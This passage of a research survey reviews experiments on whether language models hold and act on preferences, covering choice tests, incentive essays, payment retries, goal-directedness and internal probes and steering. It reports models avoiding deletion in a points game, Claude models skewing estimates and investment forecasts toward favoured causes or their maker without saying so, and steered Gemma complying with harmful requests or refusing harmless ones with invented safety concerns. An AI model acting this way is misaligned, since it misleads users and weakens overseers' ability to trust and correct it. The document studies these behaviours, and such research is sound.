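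Mikaelson and colleagues also considered whether models avoid deletion only to keep scoring. They repeated the game but told the models that this was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, which is evidence against that explanation. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers read as partial support for the explanation. But they used only 10 trials per level this time, and the estimated effect changed only from −0.20 to −0.16, so the smaller sample may account for the loss of significance.

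The experiment included no human players. It found a response to particular threats, especially deletion, that varied a lot between models. It gives little evidence that these models weigh points against harm to themselves on one general scale.

### Separating beliefs from costs

Two doctors might both decide not to treat a patient for an infection, one because she thinks an infection is unlikely and the other because he is worried about side effects. We couldn't learn their reasons from their choices alone. Likewise, if we fit a utility function only to a language model's choices, we can confuse what the model believes with what it prefers.

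Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, deal with this by asking for both. The model states its probabilities and, separately, what it would decide. The researchers then look for the cost function that best explains the decisions, given those probabilities. Suppose that treating a healthy patient costs 1 and missing an infection costs C. If p is the probability of infection, treatment is the better choice when

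p × C > 1 − p

A model that starts recommending treatment once p reaches 20% is acting as if C were 4, since 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8. If it starts at 50%, it is acting as if C were 1. Real decisions are noisier, so the method fits a probability for each choice, as the Thurstonian model does.

Yamin and colleagues applied this to four areas of medical diagnosis. Many models' decisions partly fitted a consistent set of costs, but the models had significant weaknesses in describing those costs accurately and in adopting different ones when a user asked.

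This is closer to how engineers evaluate a planner than a list of stated preferences is, because the same penalties have to explain decisions in cases with different probabilities. It doesn't show that the model minds when an infection is missed, since the model could have learned these penalties from medical writing. The models' descriptions match their decisions poorly, which is a reason not to treat what a model says about its priorities as a report of how it decides.

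### A value or a habit that went with it

Suppose a user repeatedly chooses a formal assistant that avoids harm over an informal one that is fair. She might care about avoiding harm, or she might just like formal language. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave models up to 40 examples like this, in which a moral value and a superficial feature always appeared together. They then made the assistant that avoids harm informal and the fair one formal, and asked the models which the user would choose.

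Nine models predicted the choice that matched the value only 30% of the time. Every model was below 50%, so each followed the superficial feature more often than the value. Extra examples made almost no difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the figure to 25%, and telling the models to go by the underlying value raised it only to 33%. The figure also depended on the value, and was 51% when the user had favoured tradition.

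The examples fit both explanations equally well, so a model that follows the formal language isn't making a logical mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested people only on easier tasks. When told which value a user preferred, people picked the matching option 91% of the time. Nobody asked them to infer the value from the examples, so we don't know whether they would do better than the models.

This benchmark measures what models infer about a user, not what the models themselves prefer, but its design would be useful for studying their preferences too. A model that picks shorter lists might be responding to the amount of work, the length of the prompt, or the kind of words that short lists contain. Researchers could separate these explanations in the same way, by finding features that usually occur together and offering choices in which they occur separately.

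### Questionnaires

Many researchers give models surveys designed for people. In one of the largest such studies, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. They compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey on ten broad values, such as security, achievement and tradition.

This experiment, unlike those above, directly compares models with people. The models' answers clustered in a small region at the edge of the human range or outside it. Most models were further from the country most similar to them than any two countries were from each other. The answers of 11 of the 21 models examined in detail also varied less than those of people within any country.

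The lower variation is less surprising than it sounds, because a country's figure covers many people, while a model's covers one system answering repeatedly. A single person who took the survey every day would probably also vary less than her country does. The distance from human averages is harder to dismiss, but companies train chatbots to be agreeable and open-minded, and this training would change their survey answers whether or not it changed anything else.

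Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have their own values, which they define as a stable preference structure reflected in a model's judgements. A set of paired choices is stronger evidence of such a structure than a survey answer, because someone can rate both security and freedom as very important without saying which she would give up for the other.

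## Experiments on whether preferences change behaviour

Suppose a colleague says she would rather see money go to flood relief than to an opera house. If she means it, her preference should affect what she does even when nobody is asking about it. She might work harder on a grant application for flood relief, or try again when a transfer to the relief fund fails. If her behaviour never reflected the preference, we would start to suspect that she doesn't really have it.

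To test whether a language model has a motivating desire, researchers first find out how it ranks some outcomes. In a separate conversation, they give it a task that doesn't mention the ranking but whose result supposedly affects one of those outcomes. If the model wants that outcome, it should do the task differently than it otherwise would. This is a more direct test of whether models want anything than asking them to pick A or B.

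### Essays for a good cause

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven post-trained models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, choose between pairs of outcomes. The outcomes were political policies and saving various numbers of animals, people of different religions and people of different nationalities. Zhou and Ackerman fitted a ranking to each model's choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and the rankings correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices left out of the fit. Among the nationality outcomes, for example, DeepSeek V3.2 ranked saving 60 people from Kenya highest and saving one person from Russia lowest.

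Each model then wrote two texts from prompts that were identical except for the outcome. One prompt named an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other named one from the bottom third. In the essay task, the model was told that a sponsor would fund a particular intervention if its essay won a competition. The other tasks were writing a grant proposal abstract, writing a report on a technical failure, and translating a passage from Chinese. Three other language models compared the two texts without seeing the outcomes, and the majority decided which was better.

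Texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). If those outcomes worked as incentives, the texts should have won clearly more than half. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Other changes to the prompt did affect the writing.

| Difference between the two prompts | Text counted as winning | Share of wins |
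|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high or low | The one for the high-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| With or without an appeal to try hard | The one with the appeal | 76.8% |
| Model described as "world-class" or "skilled" | The "world-class" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | The one for the harmful outcome | 40.5% |

The appeal to try hard reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, although the prize, a healthcare intervention at a children's hospital, was the same either way. The appeal also made the reports on technical failures about 66 words longer on average, whereas offering a high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one added less than two words. Some models refused to write for the harmful outcomes, which included research into weapons that target ethnic groups. Even with the refusals excluded, the texts for these outcomes were worse than those written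 for no outcome.

The win rate didn't rise significantly as the gap in utility between the two outcomes grew. The slope was 0.0040, with an interval from −0.0123 to 0.0203. A rise would be expected if the high-ranked outcomes just weren't attractive enough. Zhou and Ackerman also compared texts written for an outcome with texts written for none, and found that outcomes with higher utility didn't do significantly better. That slope was 0.0047, with an interval from −0.0060 to 0.0154.

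In a further analysis that allowed for differences between models, tasks and types of outcome, the win rate rose by an estimated 0.7 percentage points for each extra unit of utility, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.2. The gaps in utility ranged from about 0.3 to 4.2 units, so at the top of that interval the win rate would be about 12 points higher for the largest gap than for the smallest. The experiment therefore rules out an average effect close to that of the appeal to try hard, but not a small one.

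Preferences may have a small effect when they are strongest. In the tenth of pairs with the largest preference gaps, the text for the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time. The researchers trace this to the policies. Models seem to have written worse text for policies they ranked very low, much as they did for the harmful outcomes.

### Objections to the essay experiment

One objection is that the models may already have been writing as well as they could, so no incentive could have helped. The researchers answer that there was evidently room for improvement, because the texts for high-ranked outcomes were no better than the ordinary texts, and the appeal to try hard had led to clearly better ones.

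But developers train chatbots to do good work whatever the user's reasons for wanting it, and this training could stop a preference from affecting quality without removing the preference. A surgeon who operates as carefully on a stranger as on a friend may still care more about the friend. Appealing to the model to try hard doesn't resolve this problem, because the appeal changes the request. A model that writes a better essay when asked for its best work may simply be following instructions.

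The models may also not have believed the offer. Few sponsors would make saving 60 people depend on an essay competition, and a person who didn't believe the story wouldn't try harder either. The researchers reply that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing. When they let the models reason before writing, the result didn't change, and the reasoning rarely expressed suspicion. This reply is reasonable, but a model trained not to help with weapons might react to the mention of weapons whether or not it believed the story. More modest offers, such as a small donation to a named charity, would be easier to believe.

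The experiment had no human writers, so we don't know how much better people would write for an outcome they preferred.

The harmful outcomes provide the best sign of motivation in this experiment, because a model trying to prevent the weapons from being funded would write a worse essay, which is less likely to win. But the mention of weapons might make a model write worse even if it isn't trying to prevent anything. To distinguish these explanations, we could tell the model that the sponsor will fund the weapons research *unless* the essay wins. A model trying to prevent the research should then write as well as it can, while one affected only by the mention of weapons should still write badly.

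### Advice, refusals and correct answers

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) looked at a wider range of behaviour. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested five leading models from two companies, which they don't name. Each model ranked possible recipients of donations, and two ways of obtaining the ranking agreed closely. The published prompts call the recipients only "entities".

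In the first test, a user has won $1,000 in a lottery and asks which of two entities to give it to. The models' advice matched their preference rankings almost perfectly, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The rankings came from asking which entity "has the most positive impact on the world", which is roughly what most people want to know when they ask where to donate. The result therefore shows that the models answered two very similar questions consistently, but not that they wanted the money to go to a particular entity.

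The refusals are more informative, since nobody asked the models to express a ranking by refusing. When a model declined to advise the user, software repeated the question up to 100 times. All five models took more attempts to answer when the question involved entities they ranked low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. Three of them also gave different reasons for refusing, depending on the entity's rank. For the highest-ranked entities, they nearly always said the choice was personal, but for the lowest-ranked, more than a quarter of their refusals appealed to neutrality instead. A user who received one of these refusals couldn't see the pattern. However, low-ranked entities may simply be more controversial, and outsiders can't check because the researchers haven't named them.

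Slama and colleagues also tested whether models do better work for entities they rank high. A user asks for help with a yes-or-no question about a passage and promises to donate the prize to a named entity if the answer is correct. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they ranked high, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no relationship. In the clearest case, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the model's least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. On harder tasks that required web searches or breaking into practice computer systems, the entity made no significant difference, although the researchers warn that they ran too few trials to detect small effects.

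The same model more often refused to answer when a low-ranked entity would benefit, and in those cases it was more likely to object that helping would be cheating. The competition was the same whichever entity would benefit, so an objection to cheating can't fully explain those refusals.

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects on accuracy. Training to be helpful may suppress preferences that would otherwise affect accuracy, or the rankings may be associations learned from text that have little influence on anything else. They think the second explanation is probably right. Models with less training in helpfulness should show stronger effects only if the first explanation is correct.

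### Retrying a payment

In an exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) measured a model's effort by how often it retried a failed payment. They told three models to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient, such as GiveWell, a coffee fund or the Chinese Communist Party, using a tool that always returned an error. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 tried three times to pay an animal charity, waiting longer before each new attempt, and then stopped to ask the user what to do.

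In separate conversations, the models rated how much they would like each recipient to get a donation, from 0 to 100. The number of attempts rose with the rating, with a correlation of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the experiment covered only about 16 recipients, and with that few, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance. The result for Claude is fairly good evidence, while the one for Gemini is weak.

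Claude and Gemini were most persistent when the prompt let them choose the recipient, even though the recipients they chose also appeared in the other prompts. In 68% of these runs, Gemini was still going at the 300-turn limit, after about 149 attempts to send the money. GPT-5.5 was no more persistent when it could choose. Betley and colleagues conclude that having a choice itself makes Claude and Gemini more persistent. Being able to try another recipient when a payment fails may also contribute.

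Their main experiments concern what models tell people. In one, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and adds that a bet depends on the answer. In some prompts, an estimate above a threshold sends money to a good cause and a lower one sends it to a bad cause. In others, the rule is reversed. Most of the models gave different estimates under the two rules.

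In one run, the good cause would benefit if Claude Opus 4.6 answered below 40 million. A summary of its reasoning shows estimates of 54 million, 52.6 million, 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, along with repeated assurances that it was being honest. These shifts are better evidence of a motivating desire than the payments are, because models tended to move their estimates toward whichever side of the threshold would help the good cause, even though the user wanted accuracy.

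A model might still be doing what it thinks the user would like. In this experiment, a Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that the user wants the money to go to the good cause. If that is typical, models bias their estimates to please the user, though this would still be an aim that the instructions didn't state.

Pleasing the user is a less natural explanation for another result. Claude models gave a lower probability that the "AI bubble" would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than in OpenAI. The models mostly didn't acknowledge that this had affected their answer. GPT models showed no such bias toward OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. In these experiments, Betley and colleagues infer the models' values partly from the behaviour those values are supposed to explain, so the results can't independently confirm that a model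 has them.

An experiment on leisure activities avoids this problem. The models rated the activities in separate conversations, then a group of friends asked them to choose between two activities completely at random. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had rated higher. For Claude Opus 4.8, however, ratings of how good the activities would be for the user explained the choices better than how much the model itself liked them.

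### Choosing which task to do

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks. In separate conversations, the models had to pick one of two tasks and do it. They tended to pick the task they had rated higher. The researchers offered each choice twice. When a model picked the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. When it switched, the two ratings didn't differ significantly.

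The researchers stopped each reply just after the model had chosen, so this experiment measured only the choice. When the models did the tasks separately, another language model graded the quality of their work and their apparent effort. Both tended to be higher when ratings were higher, with correlations mostly between 0.3 and 0.45.

The tasks differed in many ways besides how motivating they were. One was to count from one to a billion, and others were illegal or required a body. A model that had learned which requests it can't complete would rate those requests low, avoid them and do them badly, even if it found no task more appealing than another. Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by having their models do the same task for different outcomes.

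Nahum and colleagues also tried to change the models' motivation while keeping the task the same. When they told the models that a task was probably too difficult and that there was no point in trying hard, the models avoided it if they had a choice and did it worse if they didn't. But that wording comes close to telling a model not to try. Promising a $1,000 reward, which is less like an instruction, raised the ratings and made models choose the task more often. Rewards and other encouragement didn't reliably improve the work, though.

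The ratings also seem to reflect human attitudes. They correlated at 0.47 with how motivated people thought a typical person would be. The models gave high motivation ratings to volunteering at an animal shelter, which they can't do. This suggests that the ratings come partly from descriptions of what people enjoy.

### Whether the results conflict

The studies measured different kinds of behaviour, which explains much of the apparent disagreement.

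| Behaviour | Study | Did it follow the model's preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of writing | Zhou and Ackerman | No detectable effect |
| Correct answers | Slama and colleagues | Tiny effects in some models, none in others |
| Donation advice | Slama and colleagues | Very closely |
| Refusals to advise | Slama and colleagues | Yes, in all five models |
| Retrying a payment | Betley and colleagues | Moderately |
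| Choice of task | Nahum and colleagues | Yes |

The two studies that varied only who or what would benefit agree quite well about quality, because a gain of 0.6 percentage points in accuracy would be far too small for a panel of judges to notice in an essay. The results on advice and choice of task don't contradict this, because giving advice and choosing a task are both close to stating a preference again.

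The payment results are harder to reconcile with the essay results. If a model tries longer to pay a charity it likes, we might expect it to write a better essay for that charity too. One possible reason it doesn't is that the essay instructions leave less open. A model asked for its best essay has the same standard to meet whatever the prize, but a model asked to send money has to decide how many times to retry when the payment fails. A weak preference could therefore affect the number of attempts without changing how well the model writes.

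Alternatively, models may hold back when they dislike an outcome but not make an extra effort when they like one. This would explain why harmful outcomes made the writing worse while attractive ones didn't improve it, and why models refused more often over low-ranked entities. Giving up early when a disliked recipient would get the payment could be a mild form of refusal. This doesn't explain as well why Claude and Gemini persisted when they had a free choice. Researchers could test the idea by giving one model the same liked, neutral and disliked recipients in both experiments, and checking whether it does more for liked recipients than for neutral ones, as well as less for disliked ones.

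### How fully models pursue a goal they receive

The prompts in these experiments also give the model a goal, such as winning the competition or sending the money. A model can pursue such a goal half-heartedly whatever it thinks of the prize. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has toward a given goal:

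goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

Suppose the goal is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives towers that average 15 cm. The model's towers average 16 cm, but they could average 17 cm if it measured the blocks as carefully as it does when measuring is the whole task. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

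The models could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. If two blocks are 9 cm and 8.5 cm tall, measuring each once puts them in the wrong order about a third of the time. Averaging 16 measurements of each reduces this to about 5%. The models measured blocks less often when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but it took only one of each.

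Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. The models ranked in a fairly similar order across tasks, which suggests the measure reflects a general property of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, though it still didn't use its full abilities. The researchers ran these tests in early 2025, so the scores may not apply to current models.

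A model may score low for reasons other than a lack of motivation. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their replies short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block 16 times. They measure only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt, not any goal it may have acquired in training.

### A key with no door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied one small model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved step by step through a fully visible grid toward a goal square. On the smallest grids, 97% of its moves were on a shortest route, compared with 79% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as always going right first.

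When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves that weren't on a shortest route took it closer to the key.

Nobody had asked the model to go for the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it sometimes did because it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That seems more likely than a desire for keys, since the model ignored the key in most runs. A model that wanted keys should also go around obstacles to reach one and choose a key over the goal when it could have only one of them.

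Some of the model's wrong moves may have been sensible given what it believed about the grid. The researchers used probes to estimate those beliefs and found that about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the grid the model seemed to represent. This suggests that mistaken beliefs explain some of the errors, but some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the estimated one.

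### Assigned goals and goals of one's own

A model that fetches a key to open a door is adapting its means to an end. While the instructions are in the prompt, it arguably has a motivating desire to reach the goal square. If the prompt contained a different goal square, the model would presumably go to that one instead. We can call a goal *assigned* if a system pursues it only because it was instructed to.

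To count as the system's own, a goal would have to affect its behaviour when no instruction calls for it, and sometimes even against instructions, though it could still come from training. The block tower and grid experiments provide almost no evidence about such goals. The essay experiment tested for one by offering each model something it ranked high, and found none. The giraffe estimates are better evidence, because the models' answers became less accurate even though the user had asked for accuracy. Claude's more favourable forecasts for its own maker are also better evidence. But the evidence covers only a few situations, and Betley and colleagues say they don't assume the models pursue these values everywhere.

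Helping the user could also be one of the model's own goals. A model with that goal would write equally good essays whatever the sponsor promised, which is what Zhou and Ackerman found. But a model that had only learned to produce good essays on request would do the same. A better test would use a request that defeats the user's purpose. For example, a user might paste in the rules of a competition that limits essays to 1,000 words, then ask for 3,000. A model that only follows requests should write 3,000 words, while one that is trying to help the user win should mention the limit.

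## Measurements inside the network

A model that writes equally good essays for every sponsor may not care which one wins, or it may care but have learned not to let that affect its work. Researchers can't easily tell which from its behaviour, so some look at the network's internal activity while it reads about an option and check whether any of it corresponds to how much the model favours that option.

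Finding information about the option isn't enough. When a model reads "Write a poem about cheese", its activity will reflect poetry and cheese whether or not it likes either. A state that values the option should pass three tests that a mere description would fail:

- It predicts which option the model picks, even among kinds of option that nobody used to find it.
- It changes when the model's preference changes, although the option stays the same.
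- The choice changes when researchers alter it.

Gilg and colleagues call a state like this an evaluative representation. In their example, representing ice cream as cold is descriptive, while representing it as good is evaluative.

### Probes and steering

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, typically thousands long, for every token of text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Suppose each list had only two numbers, (2, 1) for writing a poem and (1, 3) for filling in a tax return. With weights of 0.5 and −0.4 and a constant of 0.1, the poem scores 0.7 and the tax return −0.6.

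To find the weights, researchers first measure the model's preferences among many tasks. They then choose the weights that bring the scores closest to those preferences, and test the probe on tasks they left out.

A probe that predicts a model's preferences on new tasks shows only that the network's activity correlates with those preferences. If a model likes mathematics and dislikes tax returns, the probe may be detecting mathematics rather than preference. Even if the activity does contain the preference, the network might not use it when choosing, in which case changing that activity wouldn't change the choice.

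To steer a model, researchers treat the probe's weights as a direction, or vector, and add some multiple of it to the activity while the network runs. Adding twice the weights to the tax return's list turns it into (2, 2.2), which scores 0.22. The score necessarily rises, because we added what the probe measures. The experiment tests whether the model now picks the tax return more often. Researchers usually also try a random direction of the same size, since any large change to the activity might disturb the choice.

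### A preference vector in Gemma

Gilg and colleagues applied both methods to two post-trained models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They repeatedly gave each model two tasks in random order and had it choose which one to do. They then fitted a utility to every task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. They trained the probe on 4,000 tasks, tuned it on 1,000 and tested it on the remaining 1,000. The probe's input came from a prompt containing only one task, so the model had no other task to compare it with.

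On the test tasks, the probe's scores correlated with Gemma's utilities at 0.87 and with Qwen's at 0.94. To check whether the probe only recognised topics, the researchers sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained on 13 and tested on the one left out. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. They also trained a probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that represents what a text is about. This probe predicted the utilities less well, especially for new topics.

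The second test kept the same tasks but changed the models' preferences. Adding "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" to the prompt changed how often the models chose tasks about cheese. The probe's scores changed too, and across several subjects the correlation between the two changes was about 0.95. This alone isn't very convincing, since a purely descriptive probe might pick up the match between "adore cheese" and a task about cheese. Cases where the preferences conflict are better evidence. A prompt saying that the model loves mathematics and hates cheese doesn't settle whether it should choose a mathematics problem about cheese. The probe's scores still followed the models' choices in such cases, with a correlation of 0.88.

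To test whether the vector affects choice, the researchers added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. In Gemma, this moved the probability of choosing a given task from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which task they added it to. The largest change was only 6% of the average size of the network's activity. They tested 150 pairs of tasks in both orders. A vector in a random direction had no effect, and changing only one task's tokens produced roughly half the effect. The researchers chose the range of strengths after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on that choice.

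The same method failed on Qwen. The probe was more accurate there than on Gemma, but steering moved the choice by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma. For now, there is little evidence that the vector that predicts Qwen's choices also causes them. However, this was a pilot with ten pairs, and Qwen may be harder to steer because it sends different tokens through different parts of its network.

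Even in Gemma, the vector doesn't seem to be necessary for choice. When Gilg and colleagues removed the vector's direction from the model's activity, 98–99% of choices stayed the same. Oddly, removing a random direction changed more of them. They suggest that the choice depends on many directions, so the model can still choose without this one. They claim that this direction controls preference, but not that it is the only one that does.

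Steering may instead just make a task stand out, like a line in bold type on a menu. Gilg and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out every explanation of this sort. We could test this one by asking the model which task has more words. If steering changed that answer as much as it changes preferences, the vector would have more to do with selecting things than with valuing them.

This explanation fits less well with results from ordinary requests, where the model saw only one request at a time and no option could stand out from another. When the researchers pushed Gemma in the positive direction, it refused some tasks as beneath it and rated its willingness at 12 on a scale that stopped at 10. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%. When they pushed it in the negative direction, it refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns to justify this. The vector seems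 to affect a fairly broad attitude toward what the model is reading.

### One vector, opposed preferences

The evil persona that Gilg and colleagues tested has task preferences slightly opposed to the assistant's, with a correlation of −0.15. If the assistant's probe detected only what the assistant likes, its correlation with the evil persona's preferences should also be about −0.15. When the researchers applied the probe to the network's activity as it played the evil persona, the correlation was 0.24, which is positive but weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation. They compared seven personas, including a mathematician and a slacker, and each one's probe predicted every other persona's preferences better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would suggest.

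A second experiment used 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Each conversation included a response that fulfilled the request. The probe scored the harmless version 4.5 points higher on average with Gemma as the assistant, but scored the harmful version 1.2 points higher with Gemma as the evil persona. The text encoder's probe scored the harmless version higher in both cases. In Qwen, or before the response was in place, the evil persona only shrank the gap toward zero.

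Steering with the assistant's vector worked on every persona, and moved the probability of choosing a task from about 5% to 95% on average. Steering could make the evil persona choose a helpful task, so the vector doesn't simply increase obedience to the persona prompt.

These results suggest that preferences belong to the persona, while at least some of the machinery that handles them is shared across personas. This fits the simulator account, on which one network produces many characters with different aims. Gilg and colleagues found that probes were biased toward the preferences of the persona they were trained on, with no special bias toward the assistant's. If the personas were masks worn by a single agent with its own preferences, as a rival account holds, the probes might all have been biased toward one underlying ranking, but there was no clear sign of this.

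The sharing may not extend to personas trained into the network's weights. When the researchers trained Qwen further to be a sadist, the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's. But in a small Llama model, the assistant's probe transferred to 11 characters that other researchers had trained into the weights. A monitor that measures the assistant's preferences correctly might therefore fail on some retrained versions of the same model.

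### Good, true and blissful

Gemma's preference vector also separates true statements from false ones. The probe scored true statements about 1.9 standard deviations higher on average. This is strange for a measure of preference, since many true statements are unwelcome.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) offer a possible explanation in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the model's internal activity varied most, without using its answers. At the layer they chose, this direction accounted for 26% of the variation, and position along it correlated at 0.89 with how strongly the model supported a statement.

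Steering along the same direction changed whether the model called a news headline positive or negative. It also changed choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". The researchers then asked the model whether simple claims about the alphabet were right, and found that the main direction separated true claims from false ones. Activity along this direction and the earlier one was almost perfectly correlated, at 0.995. Lu and colleagues conclude that judgements of what is good and what is true share a dimension. All eight post-trained models they tested had such a dimension.

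The dimension may have more to do with agreeing than with valuing anything. A person can agree that "a" comes before "b" without wanting it to. The researchers measured the dimension at the last token before the answer, when the network is about to output "support" or "oppose", so we should expect something there to predict the answer. Steering could also make the model defend a false claim. To justify putting "ice" before "house" in alphabetical order, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". We would expect this if steering decided the verdict and the model then wrote reasons to suit it, which doesn't require the model to want any outcome.

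*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studies emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. To get a vector for "blissful", the researchers averaged the network's activity over the blissful stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

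They then offered the model 64 activities in pairs and gave each an Elo score, a rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities tended to score higher when the "blissful" vector was more active as the model read about them (a correlation of 0.71). For the "hostile" vector, the correlation was −0.74.

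Adding the "blissful" vector to the words describing an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point lead means winning about 77% of comparisons. Across the 35 emotions tested, the vectors that best predicted preference also changed it most when added.

These vectors predict choices and alter them, but steering might work by changing how the network represents the activity. A brochure that calls a walk "delightful" can make us choose the walk without changing what we like. The vectors also come from stories about invented characters. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, including other people's. They found no persistent network activity that represents the assistant's own emotional state, though they note that the model can still use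 earlier parts of the text to keep track of one. They compare the assistant to a character in a novel that the model is writing, and say their results don't imply that it feels anything.

### Pain, pleasure and confidence

Mikaelson and colleagues used a points game to test whether models would give up points to avoid a threat. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) used a similar game to study what happens inside Google's Gemma-2-9B. They told the model that picking 3, which earns the most points, would cause it pain, or that picking 2 would give it pleasure.

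With no pain or pleasure at stake, the model always picked 3. It almost never picked 3 when that meant pain, however slight. When the prompt rated the pleasure from 1 to 10, the model picked 2 about 98% of the time. When the prompt described the pleasure in words, it picked 2 only once in 400 trials, even though the descriptions went up to "exhilarating". A preference for pleasure shouldn't depend on whether the prompt uses numbers or words to describe it.

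Probes distinguished pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, starting in the network's first two layers. But every prompt contains either the word "pain" or the word "pleasure", so this shows little more than that the network encodes which word appears. A probe that only counted words did worse, although word counts are in principle enough to separate the prompts. Probes also estimated the intensity of the pain or pleasure quite well, but Bianco and Shiller fitted and tested them on the same prompts.

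Steering is a better test of whether the network uses this information. Before any steering, the average gap between the logits for "2" and "3" corresponded to a 78% chance of picking 2 over 3. The strongest push toward pleasure raised this to 90%, and the strongest push toward pain lowered it to 42%. Small pushes had almost no effect, and in one layer the effect was reversed. Pushing directly toward the token "2" changed the logits more than 35 times as much. Removing the pain–pleasure direction made very little difference. The researchers examined only the first 16 of the network's 42 layers, so the information may have more influence in later layers. They acknowledge that the model could simply have learned which choices usually go with talk of pain and pleasure.

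In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) use "value" in a different sense, taken from reinforcement learning, to mean how likely the model's current course is to succeed. They used 300 invented conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt worked. In conversations where the player had just discovered the dash rule, they subtracted Qwen3-8B's average activity before the dash from its average activity after it. The resulting direction also worked for rules they hadn't used to find it.

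On competition mathematics problems, activity along this axis dropped just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. Raising the activity made the model backtrack less often, and lowering it made the model backtrack more. The axis therefore affects whether the model persists with an approach, which is relevant to whether it functions as a motivating desire.

It is less clear whether the axis has anything to do with liking an outcome. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to pick a favourite word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. The favourite then had the highest value in 36% of trials, up from 21%. When 20 of these models were told to use their favourite word in variable names, the models also explained their code less, as if more confident in it. But raising the value of a word in the user's list didn't make the model pick that word more often.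 The researchers conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable an option is.

The two could still be connected. Researchers could test this by measuring the axis while a model retries a failed payment, as in Betley and colleagues' experiment, and checking whether the reading stays higher for charities the model likes.

| State | Predicts choice | Follows a changed preference | Alters choice |
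|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vector in Gemma (Gilg and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes, strongly |
| Preference vector in Qwen (Gilg and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Not so far |
| Common dimension (Lu and colleagues) | Yes, for verdicts | Not tested | Yes |
| Emotion vectors (Sofroniew and colleagues) | Yes | Not tested in the preference experiment | Yes |
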